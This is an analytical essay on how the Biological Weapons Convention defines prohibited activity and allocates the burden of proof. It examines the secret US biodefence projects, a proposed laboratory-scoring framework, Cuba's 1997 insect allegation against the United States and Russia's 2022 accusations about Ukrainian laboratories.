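In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. Its reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad soon published a book with more details. Enemark cautions that their work seems to be the only public source on the projects. He compares each project with the wording of Article I.

American officials had long relied on a purpose test. In November 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, issued a memorandum that allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents needed to work out defences. His successor, Brent Scowcroft, authorised "vulnerability studies" in a 1975 memorandum. Neither memorandum expressly allowed scientists to build weapons or create new pathogens to assess a threat.

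Project Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, copied a Soviet bomblet designed to spread bacteria. The contractor Battelle filled the copies with harmless substitutes and tested how well the bomblets dispersed them. Wind-tunnel experiments showed how the bomblets would fall after leaving a warhead. Before the tests, some government lawyers argued that the work was lawful as long as nobody intended it for offensive purposes. Other officials disagreed because, as the reporters put it, "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb".

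Under the subjective reading of paragraph 1, Clear Vision looks lawful, because its purpose was defensive and its contents were harmless. But a bomblet falls under paragraph 2, which has no exception for protective purposes. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiations of the BWC, said the drafters never meant to allow states to make delivery devices for defence. Otherwise a country could build all the parts of a weapon and call them defensive. In 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations took the same view in a proposed code of conduct for biodefence.

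Defenders of the project could reply that "designed" can also mean "intended". The Ad Hoc Group's 1997 draft described toxins as natural poisons "designed to" kill or incapacitate. Nobody engineers a natural poison, so the delegates who proposed that wording must have been thinking of the user's intention. In that sense, Battelle's engineers designed their copies for a wind tunnel, not for hostile use. But the wording was in brackets and came 25 years after the treaty. It is weak evidence against Leonard's account and the missing exception, so the critics have the better argument about Clear Vision.

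Their interpretation has a drawback. Enemark accepts that it would forbid even a government museum from keeping a biological bomb. By the same logic, a state that captured an enemy's bomblet could not keep it to study defenses against it.

In 1999 and 2000, Project Bacchus tested whether a terrorist could assemble an anthrax production plant from commercial equipment without any government noticing. The plant produced two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, in particles small enough to inhale. Enemark thinks the project plausibly complies with paragraph 1, since the bacteria were harmless and the amount small. He finds it harder to reconcile with paragraph 2, because the United States had assembled everything it needed to make a weapon except the dangerous microbe.

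That conclusion about Bacchus seems too harsh by Enemark's own test. If "designed" refers to engineering, the commercial equipment was designed for ordinary industry, not to use germs "for hostile purposes". The objection is stronger if the whole plant counts as one piece of equipment, because its builders chose and arranged the parts to imitate a weapons plant. But they did so to find out whether intelligence agencies would notice, which makes the argument about intentions again.

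In early 2001, Project Jefferson set out to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. Officials planned to make a gram or less. On a strict objective reading, a strain that defeats a vaccine is a type of agent with no peaceful use in any quantity. Enemark considers it fairer to say that the project had a protective purpose, because the strain already existed and defenders needed countermeasures against it. This argument depends largely on the Russian publication, which lets outsiders check the reason for the project without trusting American intentions.

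Scientists who create a threat that nobody has seen cannot offer that kind of evidence. Enemark says such work must "presumptively" violate Article I, so the holder would have to rebut that presumption. He cites scientists at Saint Louis University who used a technique that had made mousepox more dangerous to modify cowpox, which can infect people. The historian Susan Wright argued that without evidence of a threat from an engineered cowpox strain, there was no reasonable justification for making one. Her test is objective and puts the burden on the laboratory. But an enemy would hide such a strain, so the evidence might arrive too late or be too secret to publish.

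American officials did not always apply a purpose test to other countries. In 2005 the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, citing published Chinese research on how bacteria survive in aerosols. Enemark sees a double standard, because an American biodefence centre was planning similar work. He also notes that the United States had left Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson out of the annual declarations that BWC parties exchange to build confidence. Declaring them earlier would have been useful evidence that Bacchus and Jefferson were defensive, and much more convincing than an explanation given after the newspapers had found out, though it would not have made Clear Vision's bomblets lawful under paragraph 2.

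### Inferring intent from how a laboratory works

Some recent writers would keep the emphasis on intent but stop trying to prove it directly. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, a paper for a competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praise the BWC's definition as resilient because it depends on purpose, not on a list of technologies. It would cover a pathogen designed by an AI system like any other. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a rival entry, argues that technology is outpacing the definition and would expand it to cover damage to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats".

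Bijl and colleagues concede that hostile intent is practically impossible to prove. They propose to score laboratories on four indicators, each from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 4 (worst):

- technical risk, such as unjustified possession of dangerous agents or poor containment;
- executive oversight, including biosafety committees and training;
- negligence, such as missing safety plans or poor vetting of staff;
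- transparency, including whether the laboratory accepts audits and peer review.

The average gives the laboratory its overall tier, and a Tier 4 result could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues think graded scores would cause less diplomatic trouble than a verdict of compliance or violation. They also expect governments to worry about espionage and to disagree over what counts as sufficient oversight.

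The paper treats the BWC's definition as a test of intent, but several of its indicators are objective. Inspectors would look for "justified sample storage quantities", for example, and would need outside experts to say what is justified. The framework also shifts part of the burden of proof to the laboratory, which would need records of its plans, risk assessments and sample stocks to earn a good score. Missing paperwork would therefore count against it before anyone had shown a weapons purpose.

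Missing paperwork may be a better sign of poor funding and management than of weapons work, however. A disciplined weapons laboratory might score 4 on technical risk but 1 on oversight, 1 on negligence and, because of a careful cover story, 2 on transparency. Its average would be 2, which puts it in the tier the framework describes as probably peaceful. A poor but innocent vaccine laboratory might score 3, 3, 4 and 2 on the same measures, for an average of 3, the tier for clear breaches of safety norms and credible risks. Inspectors could avoid the first mistake by reviewing any laboratory that scores 4 on technical risk, whatever its average. They could reduce the second by helping poor laboratories meet the standards, which Bijl and colleagues also recommend.

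## How was Cuba's 1997 insect allegation handled?

The BWC's parties never agreed on quantity thresholds, but they agreed on a procedure for accusations. Cuba was the first state to use the full procedure, in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects over Cuban farmland. Russia is the only other state to have used the full procedure, in 2022.

### What the parties had agreed

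Under Article V, the parties promise "to consult one another and to co-operate in solving any problems" that arise under the treaty. They can do this directly or through the United Nations. The article doesn't specify a forum, a deadline or a standard for an adequate answer.

*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that the final treaty dropped Britain's plan to involve the UN Secretary-General and sends complaints to the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members can veto any inquiry into their own conduct or an ally's, so a state that suspected one of them needed another route, and Article V was the obvious one.

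At the first review conference, in 1980, Sweden proposed a committee that would establish the facts before the Security Council dealt with the politics. The parties accepted only part of this, giving any party the right to call a consultative meeting of experts from all the parties. In 1986 they agreed to co-operate with such a meeting in clarifying ambiguous or unresolved matters. They also added a right to request specialised help through the UN. A state can use this right without risking a veto, according to UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022).

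Under the timetable set by the 1991 conference, the accuser sends its request to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's official papers (the United States, Britain and Russia). They must inform all the parties immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements. The formal meeting must take place within 60 days of the request.

In a 2022 *CBRNe World* article, disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders argues that these agreements gave each party a right to ask another for clarification and gave the other a duty to respond. Review conferences have since repeated that an accusation deserves a specific and timely response. The accused state therefore has a burden of production but not a burden of proof, because nothing in the agreements requires its answer to convince anybody.

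An earlier dispute had already shown the weakness of requiring a state only to answer an allegation. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while the United States and Britain suspected a leak from a biological weapons facility. The Americans and Soviets held private consultations, which the scholar Nicholas Sims called a "dialogue of the deaf". In 1994 Meselson and colleagues traced the outbreak to spores from a military site. The Soviet government had answered the allegation, but Article V gave the Americans no way to test the answer.

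Consultation achieved more when it included access to sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Britain and the United States pressed Russia about the old weapons programme, and President Yeltsin privately admitted that it had existed. In 1992 the three governments agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but they stopped after three rounds of visits.

### Yearly declarations

Article V is also the basis for yearly declarations called confidence-building measures. The parties adopted these in 1986 as a substitute for the verification system that some of them wanted. The six forms cover topics including biodefence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons work. The parties regard the declarations as politically binding, but the treaty does not require them. No more than half of the parties submitted one in any year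 up to 2018.

These declarations are the closest the BWC comes to affirmative justification, in which a holder shows a permitted purpose before anyone accuses it. They are a weak form of it because no international body checks them. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study that drew on interviews with 53 experts, describes a lack of analysis, restricted access to many of the declarations, and doubts about their accuracy.

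Some governments volunteer more information. In 2016 Germany invited 20 international experts to its military microbiology institute in Munich and asked them to assess its compliance. The experts reported that the visit had helped reassure them that all work there had permitted purposes. Such a visit is better evidence than a form, though a host that chooses the laboratory and the date can avoid showing visitors anything awkward.

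### Who decides what the meeting finds

The 1991 conference adopted rule 28 of the review conferences' procedure for use in consultative meetings. Delegates first look for consensus. If they fail, one of them can ask for a vote, which takes place only after a 48-hour delay and needs a special majority.

Diplomats therefore try to find wording that everyone can accept, including the accuser and the accused. Each can resist a finding against itself, which no litigant before the ICJ can do. The other states could in theory outvote one of them, but at a three-day meeting like Cuba's, a delegate would have had to ask for the vote on the first day.

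### The flight and the outbreak

On 21 October 1996 a single-engined US State Department crop sprayer flew from Florida over Cuba towards Grand Cayman, with Cuba's authorisation. The plane, which normally dropped herbicide, was on its way to Colombia, where the United States was helping to destroy drug crops. *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), by VERTIC, a non-governmental group that studies treaty verification, reports Cuba's claim that the crew of a Cuban commercial aircraft saw the plane at 10.08 "apparently spraying or sprinkling unknown substances".

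On 18 December Cuban officials noted the first signs of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny crop-eating insect, in Matanzas province, which the plane had crossed. Cuba later said the insects had destroyed 20,000 tons of potatoes, cucumbers and other crops on one state farm. On 26 December it asked the US mission in Havana to explain what the plane had been doing.

The United States replied in February 1997 that its pilot had seen the Cuban aircraft below him and wasn't sure its crew had seen him, so he had marked his position with a smoke generator. Cuba did not accept this explanation. In March it told the UN Secretary-General about the insects and asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for help in fighting them, and in April it sent the UN a detailed accusation.

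Cuba made three main points in its report. The insect, which comes from Asia, was new to Cuba. Other Caribbean states such as Haiti already had it, but the infested fields were 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba closest to any of them. Cuban scientists also claimed they could date the insects' arrival to around the time of the flight.

On 6 May the State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". It said the plane could not have sprayed anything because its spray tank had been carrying fuel for the long journey. Cuba took its complaint to the UN Disarmament Commission, which did nothing, and in late June it sent the Secretary-General a letter rejecting the smoke explanation. On 30 June it asked Russia, as a depositary, to call a formal consultative meeting.

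### Three days in Geneva

The depositaries held the informal meeting on 31 July and opened the formal one on 25 August, 56 days after Cuba's request. The United States, the accused state, helped convene the meeting because it was a depositary. Ambassador Ian Soutar of Britain chaired the meeting. The delegates elected vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, who joined Soutar on the bureau, its steering committee. The official record, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997), lists 81 participating parties.

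Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to speak, and then each made a further statement. Cuba asked the meeting to create a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States opposed this, saying it had already supplied facts to dispel the suspicions. The meeting did not act on the request, and Cuba did not pursue it elsewhere in the UN.

The delegations seem to have spent only the first of the three days arguing. Several worried that the technical issues were too difficult for an immediate conclusion, so the bureau met on the second day and reported back on the third. Schlein (1997), in *Cuba / US Biological*, a Voice of America report from Geneva, wrote that the delegates saw no need at that stage for a field investigation. Soutar told her that the flight across Cuba and the infestation were clear facts, but that the meeting had not been able to establish a causal link between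 them.

Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, denied that his country had been seeking exoneration, because in his view "there was not any exoneration to be done". He added that nobody had challenged the information he had presented. His position was close to the ICJ's rule that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, since it left Cuba to show that the American explanation was false.

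Some delegates thought the meeting had been too short to resolve everything, while others thought that holding it was enough to fulfill the duty to consult. As a compromise, they invited governments to send written observations by 27 September, including comments from their own technical experts. Cuba and the United States could then comment on these observations. The bureau would try to resolve the remaining questions, and Soutar would report by the end of the year.

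### How the other governments divided

Eight of the governments that replied, including Canada and other American allies, saw no link between the flight and the infestation. China and Vietnam said they could not decide, although both were communist states like Cuba. Only North Korea supported the accusation. Lentzos and Littlewood (2022) summarise these replies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drawing on a 2011 analysis by Jonathan Tucker.

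That makes eleven, but other sources give different totals. According to Zanders, Soutar attached submissions from twelve states to his final letter, together with responses from Cuba and the United States. UNIDIR's 2022 article and the UNOG Library, the UN's library in Geneva, count thirteen, which may be Tucker's eleven plus Cuba and the United States. A total of twelve would mean either that one more government replied, whose view Tucker did not describe, or that the count includes only one of the two opponents. On any of these totals, most of the governments that replied saw no link, and the great majority of those at the meeting sent nothing.

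Juan O. Tamayo, in a press report on a study by Raymond Zilinskas, says the eight found the charge either false or unproven. The two conclusions would have the same result in court, but they differ politically, because a government that calls the charge unproven accepts that Cuba might have been right.

The bureau met on 7 October, 27 November and 15 December, and Soutar wrote to all the parties on that last day. He said that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion" because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. Lentzos and Littlewood add that the bureau lacked detailed information. Soutar did conclude that the parties had met the requirements of Article V impartially and openly.

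A court in the same position would have had to rule for one side, and under the ordinary rule on proof it would have dismissed Cuba's claim. Soutar's letter neither upheld nor dismissed the accusation. In practice the default outcome still favoured the United States, which faced no inquiry or penalty, but it did not receive the finding of innocence that a failed accusation can produce.

### What each side could have proved

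To succeed, Cuba had to show that the plane had released something other than smoke, that the substance contained insects, and that those insects had started the outbreak. Its evidence on the first point was the sighting, but The Irish Times' *Cuba blames US for insect attack* reports that the Cuban Communist Party's newspaper described a white or greyish substance, which a smoke generator might also produce. The sighting was consistent with both accounts, so Cuba's case rested on timing and geography.

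The timing offered only weak support for Cuba's allegation. Officials noticed the insects 58 days after the flight, and an infestation that began some weeks earlier or later could have looked much the same by then. Sources also disagree about when the insects were first found. *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), gives the date as March 1997. Cuba reported the insect to the Food and Agriculture Organization that month, so EPPO may have recorded the date of the report instead. By August the insects had infested about 9,000 hectares, two thirds of them in Havana province rather than Matanzas. They could have spread there from Matanzas, but by the time the delegates met, the location of the infestation was no longer clear evidence that the flight had caused it.

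Cuba's geographic evidence had a similar weakness. The insect had been in the Caribbean since 1985. A gap of 600 kilometres is a good argument against the insect having spread from field to field, but the insect could have arrived on imported plants. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ accepted circumstantial evidence only if it left no room for reasonable doubt, and Cuba's evidence fell well short of that standard.

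The American evidence had gaps too. According to Zanders, Cuba does not seem to have challenged the United States to show that the plane's spraying equipment could not disperse insects or their eggs, and the United States did not address the point. If the tank held fuel, the equipment's capabilities hardly mattered. But only the United States could have proved what was in the tank, for instance with fuelling records. Under the ICJ's reasoning in the Diallo case, a court might have expected a public authority to produce such records.

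Cuba, the accuser, had the rest of the evidence in its fields, whereas in the case of a secret laboratory the accused holds nearly all of it. Independent scientists could have compared the genes of the Cuban insects with those of insects elsewhere in the Caribbean, but neither side asked for this, and the United States did not ask for an international investigation in Cuba. A close match with Haitian insects would have favoured natural spread, or at least a regional source. A match with a distant population would have been awkward for the United States but not conclusive, since imported plants could also have brought the insects from there.

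Both governments had reasons to avoid an investigation. The United States would suffer no formal consequence if the question stayed open, so an investigation offered it little, carried some risk, and might also have implied that there was a case to answer. For Cuba, an inconclusive result was better than a scientific finding that it was wrong. Tucker thought Cuba seemed content to have aired its allegations in a formal meeting. Cuba did not ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged attack or seek specialised help from bodies such as the World Meteorological Organization. A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI would have faced an American veto.

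### An attack, not a holding

Cuba alleged an attack, so the dispute was about whether the attack had happened, not about the purpose of a stock. Nobody could have argued that dropping crop pests on a neighbour's farms was peaceful. Whether the release had happened should have been easier to settle than what a vial of anthrax is for, because a release is a physical event that leaves insects behind. But a stock can still be in the freezer when inspectors arrive, whereas the plume from a release disappears within minutes. The failure to settle the Cuban case is therefore only limited evidence that consultation would also fail in a dispute over a laboratory.

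Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons. At their fourth review conference, which met from 25 November to 6 December 1996, the parties declared for the first time that any use would violate the article. The flight took place a month before the conference opened, and Cuban officials noticed the insects twelve days after it closed.

It was also legally unclear whether the treaty covers insects. Britain's 1969 draft referred to death and disease by "infection or infestation" in people, animals or crops. The negotiators dropped that phrase along with the ban on use, so the final text does not specify how a biological agent must cause harm. Zanders notes that nobody doubts the treaty covers microbes and toxins that harm crops, but that it does not mention infestation.

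The wording of Article I favours including insects, because it covers "microbial or other biological agents". Montana State University's *The Role of Insects as Biological Weapons* reads the phrase as covering all living agents. The drafters removed the only word that clearly referred to pests, but this is weak evidence that they meant to exclude insects, because they removed it as part of a larger cut.

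Some governments had reservations about discussing infestation under Article V, but they agreed to hear Cuba without prejudice to the legal question. Mahley told the delegates that this was "a consultative meeting, it is not a gathering to define the convention". Under this compromise, the United States could still have argued that the treaty did not apply, even if Cuba had proved every fact.

### Two verdicts on the procedure

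Most later commentators judge the procedure a diplomatic success. Both governments put their case to other states, and Cuba let the matter rest. Zanders writes that the meeting worked well as a way to manage conflict. UNIDIR's 2022 article says that a bureau drawn from several regions gave the result collective legitimacy, that the one-month deadline for observations was useful, and that the second round of comments let the two opponents respond to everyone else.

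The procedure failed to establish what happened, and Lentzos and Littlewood call Cuba's experience "underwhelming". The bureau's final report was not public. The procedure did calm the dispute by leaving its central question unanswered, but this worked partly because Cuba was willing to stop. A more persistent accuser could have rejected the result, and an accused state that cared more about its reputation might have resented the lack of a finding in its favour.

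Soutar concluded from the case that the parties needed an effective verification protocol as soon as possible, and the Ad Hoc Group was negotiating one at the time. In an article on the talks in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1997), Tóth, the group's chairman, argued that states could not tell whether an activity was justified because they had no verification system for checking it against the needs of a particular country, company or facility. He did not see the BWC's definition as the problem.

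Some delegations wanted routine visits to declared facilities as well as investigations of suspected violations. Others feared for commercial secrets and wanted only declarations and investigations. China, Russia and others insisted that consultation stay voluntary and that the protocol prevent "frivolous requests" for investigations. Tóth called the procedure for starting an investigation a critical issue, and Cuba's request had failed at this step.

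## What did Russia's 2022 biolab claims show about the burden?

Russia pursued its accusation further than Cuba, which had let its own drop after the other governments heard it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia called the second formal consultative meeting in the BWC's history, then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Cuba had alleged an attack, but Russia's charge was mainly about what the laboratories held and why, so it depended on the purpose of the work there.

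### The programme behind the accusation

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials worried that its weapons scientists, who were losing their income and status, would sell what they knew. The United States set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to secure old weapons sites and find those scientists civilian work. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) later took over the spending. In August 2005 the Pentagon and Ukraine's Ministry of Health signed an agreement to keep dangerous pathogens and expertise out of weapons programmes, and the United States funded Ukrainian laboratories and disease surveillance.

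Russia once took part in this kind of work. In 1994 it joined the United States, Japan and the European Union in founding a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, but in 2010 it announced that it would leave. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) traces Russia's campaign against American-funded laboratories to Georgia in 2008 and finds early articles about Ukraine from 2013.

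On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian government tweeted that Ukraine had carried out an emergency clean-up to hide a military biological programme. Ukrainian scientists had destroyed pathogens, but they did so on the advice of the World Health Organization, because an attack on a laboratory or careless handling by soldiers could have released them. Russia also compiled a dossier of more than 300 pages, partly from documents it said were classified and came from captured laboratories. Zanders found that many of these documents had been freely available for years, some on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv.

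The accusation also served to justify the war. In *Right of Reply*, the American statement on the dispute at the 2022 review conference, Ward (2022) quoted President Putin's claim that weapons components in Ukraine had "forced" Russia to begin its military operation. Under the BWC, a laboratory keeps operating by default while other states discuss it, but Russia invaded without waiting for that discussion.

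### Odesa's test tubes and other questions

Russia's most specific evidence about quantities came from Ukraine's own Health Ministry, which inspected the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa in December 2018. According to the Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022), the inspectors counted 654 strains in the national collection: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularemia (an infection people catch from rodents and ticks), 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis, a livestock disease. The institute could not show the inspectors why it needed many tubes of the same strains, and only one of its three studies that year used the living cultures. Russia concluded that "the absence of the need for such accumulation" allowed it to assert a violation of Article I.

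That argument follows the objective reading of "no justification". But Russia never estimated how much an institute of this kind would need, and it counted strains and tubes, not amounts of bacteria. The Russian Federation's parallel paper, *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), put the number of cholera "storage units" at 422, while the questions to Ukraine put it at 497.

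The questions to Ukraine also contain an innocent explanation. Some of the material came from Bioprom, a defunct company that had used it to make diagnostic and immunological products. A commission was supposed to decide by June 2002 which strains were worth keeping, but the inspectors found that nobody had done the work, which suggests 16 years of neglect. On a strict objective reading, neglect would not excuse a large enough surplus, but it is poor evidence of a weapons programme.

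The public reply on this point was general. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Ukraine, like many countries, ran public health laboratories to detect and diagnose disease (United Nations, United Nations coverage of the meeting of 27 October 2022). This explains why an anti-plague institute would have cholera and anthrax, but not why it would keep duplicate tubes.

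Russia's second line of questions was about the types of pathogen studied. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) argued that Ukraine's urgent problems were diseases such as measles, tuberculosis and HIV, while the American-backed laboratories studied anthrax, tularemia and other potential weapons agents. But the same paper listed cholera among the urgent problems and described a 2011 outbreak of 54 cases in Mariupol. It also acknowledged that tularemia occurs naturally throughout Ukraine. Russia also complained about a study of African swine fever in wild boar near its border, although it reported that the disease had cost it more than 47 billion roubles since 2008, which is a good reason for a neighbour to study it.

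The comparison with common diseases was a weak test. Governments control measles mainly by vaccinating children, but they watch for anthrax because it is rare and dangerous. Russia also objected to research on how migratory birds and bats spread infections, calling the animals a possible means of delivering biological weapons. Thomas-Greenfield answered that public health laboratories routinely study migratory animals, and that birds and bats cross borders, so as weapons they would threaten Ukraine as much as anyone else. Her reply was specific and fits the facts better than Russia's suspicion does.

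Russia's third line of questions was about military funding. Russia said that by 2020 the Pentagon was financing work in 30 Ukrainian laboratories through DTRA and the contractor Black & Veatch, and that some recipients belonged to Ukraine's Defence Ministry. It also pointed out that America's yearly declarations to other BWC parties left out projects abroad. According to the US State Department's (2022) summary of the joint reply in Geneva, technical experts explained that the assistance covered public health facilities, biosafety and disease surveillance, which Article X of the BWC encourages states to share. *The Contribution of Cooperative Threat Reduction Partnerships to Global Health Security* (Armenia's Security Council, 2022) reproduces a joint statement in which partner governments declared that the work had "nothing to do with weapons".

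Article I does not restrict who may pay for peaceful or protective work. Military funding is still a reasonable ground for a question, since the Soviet weapons programme at Biopreparat used military money behind a civilian front. But much of the work here was public. The United States described its projects in regular reports on Article X, Congress discussed the funding in open hearings, and the scientists published papers. Russia had a fair point that the yearly declarations omitted the projects, but this is weak evidence of concealment when other documents described them.

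Russia also asked about an American patent, issued in 2015, for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. It argued that the device must already exist because American law requires a complete description of an invention. But an inventor can describe a machine without building it, and a government does not adopt an invention by granting a patent for it.

### From the June questions to the Geneva meeting

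Russia had taken its claims to the Security Council three times by the end of May 2022, before it tried the BWC's own consultation procedure. States generally regard consultation as the step before the Council. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), an expert brief, refers to this reversed order in its headline, *Missing Evidence and a Reversed Logic*.

On 13 June Russia sent the United States a note with its questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States answered on 23 June that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused on 28 June and the next day asked for a formal consultative meeting. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine. The United States later complained that the note contained assertions rather than real questions.

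The depositaries kept to the timetable the parties agreed in 1991. They held the informal meeting after 28 days and opened the formal one on 26 August, 58 days after the request. It resumed from 5 to 9 September under György Molnár of Hungary. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 parties and one signatory, Syria. On 7 September, 42 parties made national statements, some for groups of states. The sessions were private, as in 1997, but this time governments could publish their papers, and more than 70 are available.

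Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, went through the statements and sorted the governments by what they had actually supported.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought questions remained | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the BWC and consultation without taking sides | 12 |
| Took no public position | 25 |

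The United States and Ukraine make up the rest of the 90. The 42 states that rejected the allegations are not the same 42 that spoke, because the Czech Republic spoke for 35 governments. Lentzos objects to press accounts of a 35 to 7 split, which imply that seven other governments endorsed the charge, although none did. Even China, Russia's most active supporter, argued only that the United States should give fuller answers.

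The parties agreed on a report that welcomed the efforts of all three governments to clarify their positions and recorded that "no consensus was reached regarding the outcome". Consensus was never likely because, as in 1997, it required both sides of the dispute to agree.

### When the accuser decides what counts as an answer

In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022), Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe said that the questions "still remain unresolved". They said they had not received "exhaustive explanations that could completely allay the doubts", and they called for the use of every available mechanism, including Article VI.

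This standard shifts the burden from the accuser, who no longer has to show that something is wrong, to the accused, who has to remove all doubt to the accuser's satisfaction. Russia's paper to the United States went further and treated American silence on earlier complaints as confirmation that they were valid. According to Ward, Russian delegates were already circulating a draft of the joint statement on the first day of the meeting, before the United States and Ukraine had begun their presentation. The draft concluded that the two countries had failed to answer.

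As the accuser, Russia also controlled the number of questions. Zanders reports that Ukraine and the United States addressed the concerns they had received in advance, but the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. Some questions were hard to answer as written. Russia's paper to Ukraine described a project called TAP-6 as a study of swine fever in wild boar, then asked why TAP-6 dealt with glanders, a disease of horses.

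Long lists of questions favour the accuser, because even an innocent government is likely to fail to answer at least one satisfactorily. The longer the list, the weaker such a failure is as evidence of guilt. Suppose an innocent government has a 95 per cent chance of answering any one question to everyone's satisfaction, and that the questions are independent. Its chance of failing on at least one is 5 per cent with a single question, 64 per cent with 20 and 92 per cent with 50. Suppose also that a guilty government always fails on at least one, and that observers began by thinking a weapons programme as likely as not. At least one failure would then raise the probability of a programme to about 95 per cent with a single question, but only to 61 per cent with 20 and 52 per cent with 50.

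China's position is worth considering, however. Its ambassador, Geng Shuang, told the Council that Russia's complaint was reasonable because some questions had gone unanswered in Geneva, and that the Council should not block it. The parties had agreed at their review conferences that an accusation deserves a specific response. If an accused state could end a dispute by declaring its own answers sufficient, a guilty state would do so. The Soviet government, for example, gave a false explanation for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

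So neither side can sensibly decide whether an answer is good enough, because the accuser could extend the burden of production forever and the accused could reduce it to almost nothing. A third party has to judge, but in Geneva the only third parties were other governments, each giving its own opinion. Most of those that took a position thought the United States and Ukraine had answered, but the procedure had no way to turn that opinion into a finding.

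Answering an accusation is also much more burdensome than making one. The accused has to send experts, explain its projects and perhaps reveal sensitive details, and its scientific partnerships can suffer even if nobody believes the charge. Global Affairs Canada (2022) reminded the meeting that Canada had faced a similar disinformation campaign in 2011 over a joint project with Kyrgyzstan. Several poorer countries worried that such accusations would discredit the assistance they receive under Article X. An accuser that wants publicity can therefore benefit from a hearing even if it loses.

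### What the Security Council wanted to see

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October. Article VI lets a state complain when it "finds" that another is in breach, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The Security Council "may" then investigate, and all parties must co-operate if it does. Zanders points out that these terms fit together badly, because the accuser has to be certain before an investigation that might never happen. The parties had never defined what evidence a complaint needs, and no state had used the article before.

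Three days later Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the technical or operational capacity to investigate. Mexico's delegate took the UN's lack of evidence as a reason not to proceed. This was a weak reason, because the UN had no means of looking for evidence. Russia had raised a similar objection earlier in the year, when it dismissed the UN's assurances because they relied on Ukraine's own declarations. The Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia was not alleging use.

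Russia's draft resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, and given it 28 days, until 30 November, to report. According to Security Council Report (2022), an organisation that follows the Council's work, some members wanted the text to spell out the commission's mandate, structure and methods, since it would set a precedent. Zanders writes that Russia does not seem to have taken up the suggestion.

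Access to the evidence would have been a problem even with a better text. UN investigators could not have entered Ukraine without its permission. Russia had occupied the places where it said it had found incriminating documents, so the accuser controlled evidence that the accused state usually controls. Months had passed, and nobody could guarantee that the sites or papers were untouched. Ukraine had repeatedly asked Russia what had happened to biological materials in the occupied laboratories, and told the Council it had received no answer.

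The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted for the draft, while the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records their reasons, and several of them amount to a rule about the burden of proof:

- Mexico said that the accuser has to provide evidence to activate the next step, and that Russia had not.
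- Norway had reviewed the annexes and found mostly Russia's own "assertions, interpretations and conclusions", which fell short of "probable cause" for an investigation.
- Ghana thought Article VI should require "a compelling prima facie case".
- The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement first on what should trigger the article and how it should work.

These delegates were setting a threshold for opening an investigation, which has to be lower than the standard for finding a violation. Otherwise an accuser would have to prove its case before anyone could help it gather evidence. Ghana's version resembles Britain's 1968 proposal, which never became part of the BWC. Ghana's version is only one abstaining state's view of what the treaty needs, but it would give the accused a right not to answer an unsupported charge and would not require the accuser to be certain. Ghana did not declare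 Russia's claim false, and had repeatedly argued that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle the matter.

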